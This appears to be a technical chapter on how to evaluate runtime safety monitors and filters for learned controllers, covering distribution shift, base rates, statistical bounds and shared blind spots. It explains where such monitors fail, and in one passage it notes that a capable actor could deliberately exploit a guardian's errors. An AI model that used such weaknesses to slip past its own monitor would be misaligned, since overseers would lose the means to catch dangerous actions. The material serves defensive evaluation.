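A guardian can do well in every test and still fail in use. Tests cover a particular actor in a particular range of situations, and both can change afterwards. Once the guardian starts blocking actions, some of the evidence that would reveal a failure disappears. Serious dangers may also be so rare that an ordinary test contains none.

### When the actor changes

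An actor that keeps learning reaches new states and proposes new actions, so the guardian faces situations that were missing from its training data. This is how the Road Runner actor ended up at the top of the screen. The same problem arises when a developer installs a new version of the actor or gives the actor a different task.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four vision-language-action models. The monitor used the actor's internal activations to predict whether an attempt would fail. On the task the monitor had learned from, a failing attempt got a higher danger score than a successful one 62% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. That fell to 53.6% after a switch to another task and another version of the actor. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix this drop,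 because it doesn't change which attempts score higher.

Retraining the monitor can help, but it gives little protection just after a change. Jadhav and colleagues refitted the last layer of the monitor's network after every attempt, using only whether the attempt had succeeded or failed. This raised the figure after a switch to 65.6%. In the first ten attempts after a switch, however, the retrained monitor did no better than the fixed one, at 53%. It reached 71% in attempts 21 to 30. On the original task, where nothing had changed, the retrained monitor scored 56%, compared with 62% for the fixed one.

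The alarm threshold has to adapt too. Jadhav and colleagues adjust it only after successful attempts, because only then can an alarm be false. In simulation, each false alarm raised the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowered it by 0.005, so the changes balanced at the target rate of one false alarm in ten successes. The false alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9% overall, but reached 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. When the researchers also adjusted the threshold after failures, correct alarms raised it too, and on one set of tasks the monitor flagged only 29% of failures instead of 94%.

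Retraining can also be the wrong response. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a loose camera mount, which needs repair. A robot that retrains on every such deviation may learn to compensate for its own hardware as it wears out.

### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A guardian could instead detect unfamiliar situations and avoid them. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, added this ability to the latent safety filter described earlier. To show why it is needed, they used a simulated car whose world model was trained without recordings of the car entering one of two forbidden zones. When the model predicted a path into that zone, its predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place outside it. A filter that relied on this prediction would have approved the path.

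Their system trains several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where there are plenty of recordings and disagree where there are few. The system counts strong disagreement as a failure, and the filter learns to steer away from it in advance. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

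| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent safety filter with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter reduced failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but it overrode more than a third of the actor's actions. Its statistical guarantee only limits false alarms. Seo and colleagues chose the threshold so that familiar situations rarely count as unfamiliar, but this doesn't guarantee that the filter detects any particular share of unfamiliar situations.

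*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which deals with filters for language-model agents, notes that a calibrated guarantee can become invalid if the share of dangerous actions changes or if there is a gradual change during a task.

### Blocked actions have no outcome

When a guardian blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. Suppose an actor proposes 10,000 actions, the guardian blocks 200 of them, and three of the others cause accidents. The record would be the same whether all 200 blocked actions were dangerous, in which case the guardian caught 98.5% of the dangerous actions, or none of them were, in which case it caught 0%.

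Blocking actions also makes it harder to retrain the guardian. After a block, the fallback takes over and usually no harm follows. If the system labels the blocked action by what happened next, it will record a dangerous action as harmless, and the guardian will learn to allow it. Leaving out blocked actions avoids this error, but the new data will then contain few examples of the dangers the guardian already catches. The retraining method in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* requires the outcome of every attempt. Jadhav and colleagues point out that stopping an attempt hides its outcome, and in their main tests the monitor ran without stopping any attempts.

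Running blocked actions in a sufficiently accurate simulator can supply the missing outcomes. Where failures do no harm, the system can also let through a random sample of the actions it would have blocked. If it let through 10 of the 200 and two caused accidents, the best estimate would be that 40 of the 200 were dangerous. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 111. This method cannot be used for dangerous drug doses. Experts could review the blocked doses instead, but they could only give an opinion about what would have happened.

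### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a guardian is right about 99% of dangerous actions and 99% of harmless ones. In a million actions:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous actions | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about 1% of the blocks prevent any harm. To raise that to 50%, the guardian would have to block only about one in 10,000 harmless actions, instead of one in 100. Overall accuracy doesn't help judge such a guardian, because one that never blocked anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

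Test data often hide this problem because hazardous situations are far more common in them than in ordinary use. In the data that Shan and colleagues collected for their robot guardian, 29% of the examples were hazardous. If the imaginary guardian above were tested on the same mix, about 98% of its blocks would be correct.

A second check can reduce false alarms. If a slower monitor with the same accuracy reviewed every block, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain, and the pair would still catch 98 of the 100 dangers. But two monitors often err on the same cases, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

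Rarity also makes it hard to set the alarm threshold. Suppose a designer has n examples of dangerous actions and sets the threshold just low enough to block them all. A new dangerous action is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of danger scores, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring below all the known examples and getting through. With 19 examples, the designer can promise to miss no more than 5% of dangerous actions. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 99 examples. *What Can Be Enforced?* notes that a filter with too few examples can meet a stricter target only by blocking everything. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting 99 examples would take about 990,000 actions.

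### What does a record with no failures prove?

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after 3,000 trials without a failure, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

If a guardian completes 3,000 trials without a failure, they show, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a million uses would bring 1,000 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* gives a more general formula that allows for some failures. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 0.1% to 0.16%.

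Small tests provide much weaker evidence of safety. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) reports ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a delivery robot's path. The robot avoided them every time, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Derajić fairly presents the trials as a demonstration that the system runs on a real robot.

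The formula also requires independent trials that resemble real use. Three thousand consecutive decisions on one journey don't count as 3,000 independent trials, because the road, the weather and the sensor faults are mostly the same throughout. The result applies only to the version tested, so an actor that keeps learning may never complete 3,000 trials as the same version. *Physical AI* recommends new physical trials for a revised policy, including on tasks that it used to do well.

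Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. In one case study, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* checks several learned guardians by starting a simulated racing car from a million different states. It certifies, with very high confidence, that at most 1% of the states in each guardian's verified safe set lead to a violation. But each simulation lasts only two seconds, so the result doesn't cover later crashes or differences between the simulated car and a real one.

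### Shared blind spots

A guardian adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the actor. Suppose an actor proposes something dangerous once in 100 decisions, and a guardian misses 5% of dangerous actions in tests. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 2,000 decisions. Now suppose both learned from recordings made on dry roads, the actor makes all of its dangerous proposals on wet roads, and the guardian misses 60% of them. Dangerous actions then get through 12 times as often, about once in 167 decisions.

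Uncertainty estimates can also share the blind spots of the model they check. The networks that Seo and colleagues use to measure disagreement learn from the same recordings as the world model, so they may all agree on a wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation. The robot guardian from Shan and colleagues relies on the actor's own video network. A test can share a policy's blind spots too, as when researchers evaluate a sepsis policy in the same kind of patient model used to train it.

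A guardian is less likely to share the actor's errors if it uses different data, a different sensor or a simple physical rule. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, the geometric check and the learned guardian each did better on a different kind of hazard, so a combination might catch more than either alone, but with more false alarms. To find out how much a guardian adds, designers should test it on dangerous actions that the actor actually proposes, because invented ones may be much easier to detect.

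A sufficiently capable actor could also exploit the guardian's errors deliberately, and so could an outsider who influences the actor. Average error rates would then give little reassurance, because the dangerous actions would be the ones the guardian gets wrong. The 3,000-trial calculation would not apply either. Designers can make evasion harder by keeping the guardian's code and settings out of the actor's reach, and they can search for its errors before anyone else does.

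### Safe sets that are empty or wrong

Some guardians learn a safe set, the states from which the machine can still avoid failure. Derajić tested learned safe sets in October 2026 on 15 simulated systems, ranging from a pendulum to a quadrotor drone with 13 state variables. The test started each machine from many states and always took the action that the network rated safest. It measured three things:

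- the *false-safe rate*, the share of states classed as safe from which the machine broke a limit;
- the *false-unsafe rate*, the share of states classed as unsafe from which it stayed within the limits;
- the *effective safe volume*, the share of all states that the network classed as safe and that passed the test.

Derajić compared three ways of training the networks. The first uses only an equation that the safety values must satisfy. The second adds examples from a search that samples actions across the machine's whole range. The third adds examples from a search that uses only extreme actions, such as full torque in one direction. The table gives the false-safe rate for five of the systems, with the effective safe volume in brackets.

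| System | Equation only | Actions from the whole range | Extreme actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 100% (0%) | 0% (8%) | 0% (22%) |
| Cart with a pole | 88% (6%) | Empty set | 0.2% (32%) |
| Landing rocket | 76% (9%) | 56% (2%) | 1.2% (24%) |
| Body of a four-legged robot | 100% (0%) | Empty set | 0.1% (7%) |
| Quadrotor | 5.8% (88%) | 1.2% (91%) | 1.1% (91%) |

Training a network on the equation alone often failed because the equation has useless solutions, like the reachability equation for the parked car described earlier. A network can satisfy it by giving every state the same negative score, which makes the safe set empty. Four of the five networks trained this way on the pendulum had an empty safe set, and the fifth was wrong about every state it classed as safe. The pendulum has only two state variables, so this problem can occur even in simple systems.

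Sampling from the whole range of actions often made the networks too cautious. Saving a falling pendulum can require sustained full torque, which random sampling rarely produces, so the network learned to classify many recoverable states as unrecoverable. Searching with extreme actions worked much better, with an average false-safe rate below 1.2% on all 15 systems.

Either error rate can look perfect even when the safe set is useless. An empty safe set contains no false-safe states, but a guardian that used it would reject every action. For the body of the four-legged robot, the networks trained only on the equation had a false-unsafe rate of 0%, although almost every state they classed as safe led to a violation. They chose actions so poorly that the robot failed from nearly every state, so hardly any state they classed as unsafe turned out to be safe.

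Derajić's design never counts a state that already breaks a limit as safe, however wrong the network is, because it scores a state by taking the present distance to the limit and subtracting a learned correction that can't be negative. The rest of the evidence comes from simulations of limited length, without disturbances such as wind.

An accurate safe set doesn't guarantee a safe guardian, and a guardian with an inaccurate one can still prevent collisions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* also tests guardians on a simpler simulated car, whose true safe set can be calculated. One guardian had a false-safe rate of only 2.35%, but the car finished just 73 of 100 runs without a collision, probably because of an approximation that made the guardian's score easier to use while driving. Another guardian wrongly classed 37% of states as unsafe, yet the car never crashed and got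 further along the track than with any other guardian.

The fallback may also fail even when the safe set is accurate. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports such a case for DeepReach, an existing method for learning safe sets. In one large simulated space, all but 0.7% of the states that DeepReach classed as safe were truly safe, but its own safety policy still collided from 13% of them. Average error rates can also hide mistakes at the edge of the safe set, where a guardian has to decide whether to intervene. *Contract2Reach* (2026) found that in a system with 40 state variables, serious errors at the boundary barely changed the average because they affected such a small share of all states.

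### Searching for bad cases

Random tests may never reach the conditions in which a controller performs worst. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, May 2026) presents REGUARD, a system that searches for those conditions. It is unrelated to ReGuard, the language-model guardian described earlier. The researchers tested REGUARD on three controllers trained by reinforcement learning: Sage, which decides how fast a computer sends data; Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. Failure in these controllers means poor performance rather than physical harm.

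REGUARD works in a cycle:

1. A search program varies the network conditions within realistic limits.
2. The system runs the controller and several conventional methods under the same conditions. The search looks for the largest *regret*, which is the best conventional result minus the controller's result.
3. The system compares their decisions to find out where the controller went wrong and in which direction.
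4. It turns these mistakes into simple rules. When a rule matches the current state, REGUARD adjusts the controller's action or limits its choices. Otherwise it leaves the controller alone.
5. It searches again, this time against the protected controller.

REGUARD searches for conditions where a controller has high regret, meaning that it falls far behind the best conventional method. Using regret excludes conditions so bad that no method could do well. Sage was only 1.7% behind on ordinary traffic but 63.8% behind under the conditions that REGUARD found. Across the three controllers, the gaps under such conditions were 43% to 64%. The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of these gaps, and after three rounds Sage was only 3.8% behind in the worst conditions that the search could find. The rules also slightly improved performance on ordinary traffic, whereas retraining the controllers on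 difficult cases could make that performance much worse.

The rules are short enough for a person to read. In one bad case, Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle. The rules detect this situation and make the fast servers available again.

REGUARD avoids two of the problems described above. It runs the alternatives side by side, which shows the results of both the controller's choices and the better ones. It also repeats the search after adding the rules, because the protected controller may have new weaknesses. But it needs a realistic simulator or test network, and it can't detect a failure that all the conventional methods share. A search can prove that a controller can perform as badly as it does in the worst case found, but can't rule out worse cases. Hè and colleagues prove that the result is close to the true worst case only if the search works well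 and the best conventional method is nearly optimal.

### What an evaluation should report

For a monitor that watches a robot, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends measuring false alarms, missed failures and usable warning time. It also asks for independent trials and for separate data to set the threshold. A guardian acts as well as watches, so its evaluation should cover more:

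- **Harm and completed tasks, with and without the guardian.** Both versions should start from the same conditions. Stopped attempts need their own count, because a filter that stops everything would otherwise look safest.
- **Missed dangers and false alarms at the rate of danger expected in use.** The number of interventions per hour or per day shows whether people could review them.
- **Usable warning time.** This should run from the alarm to the last moment at which the fallback could still prevent harm. Jadhav and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful attempt would have ended, but they note that the failure may already be unavoidable by then.
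- **The cause of each remaining failure.** The monitor may have missed the danger or detected it too late, the fallback may have failed, or a movement that the guardian accepted earlier may have set up the accident. The guardian can also cause harm itself, as when fixed rules made glucose swing between high and low.
- **The size and accuracy of any learned safe set, with separate results near its boundary.** *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a measure called *verified volume*, the share of all states that lie in a region with a certified violation rate of at most 1%. An empty safe set scores zero on this measure, and so does one too unsafe to certify.
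- **The number of independent trials and the highest failure rate they leave plausible.** "No failures in 50 trials" should come with the limit of about 6%.
- **A check on blocked actions.** The evaluation should say how many of them the researchers ran in a simulator or reviewed in some other way, and how many proved dangerous.
- **Results under new conditions and after a deliberate search for bad cases.** Readers also need to know which data, models and sensors the actor and guardian share.
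- **The version of the actor and guardian in each test.** If either changes, the evaluation should include new trials, and if anyone plans to remove the guardian, it should include tests of the actor alone in a setting where failure does no harm.
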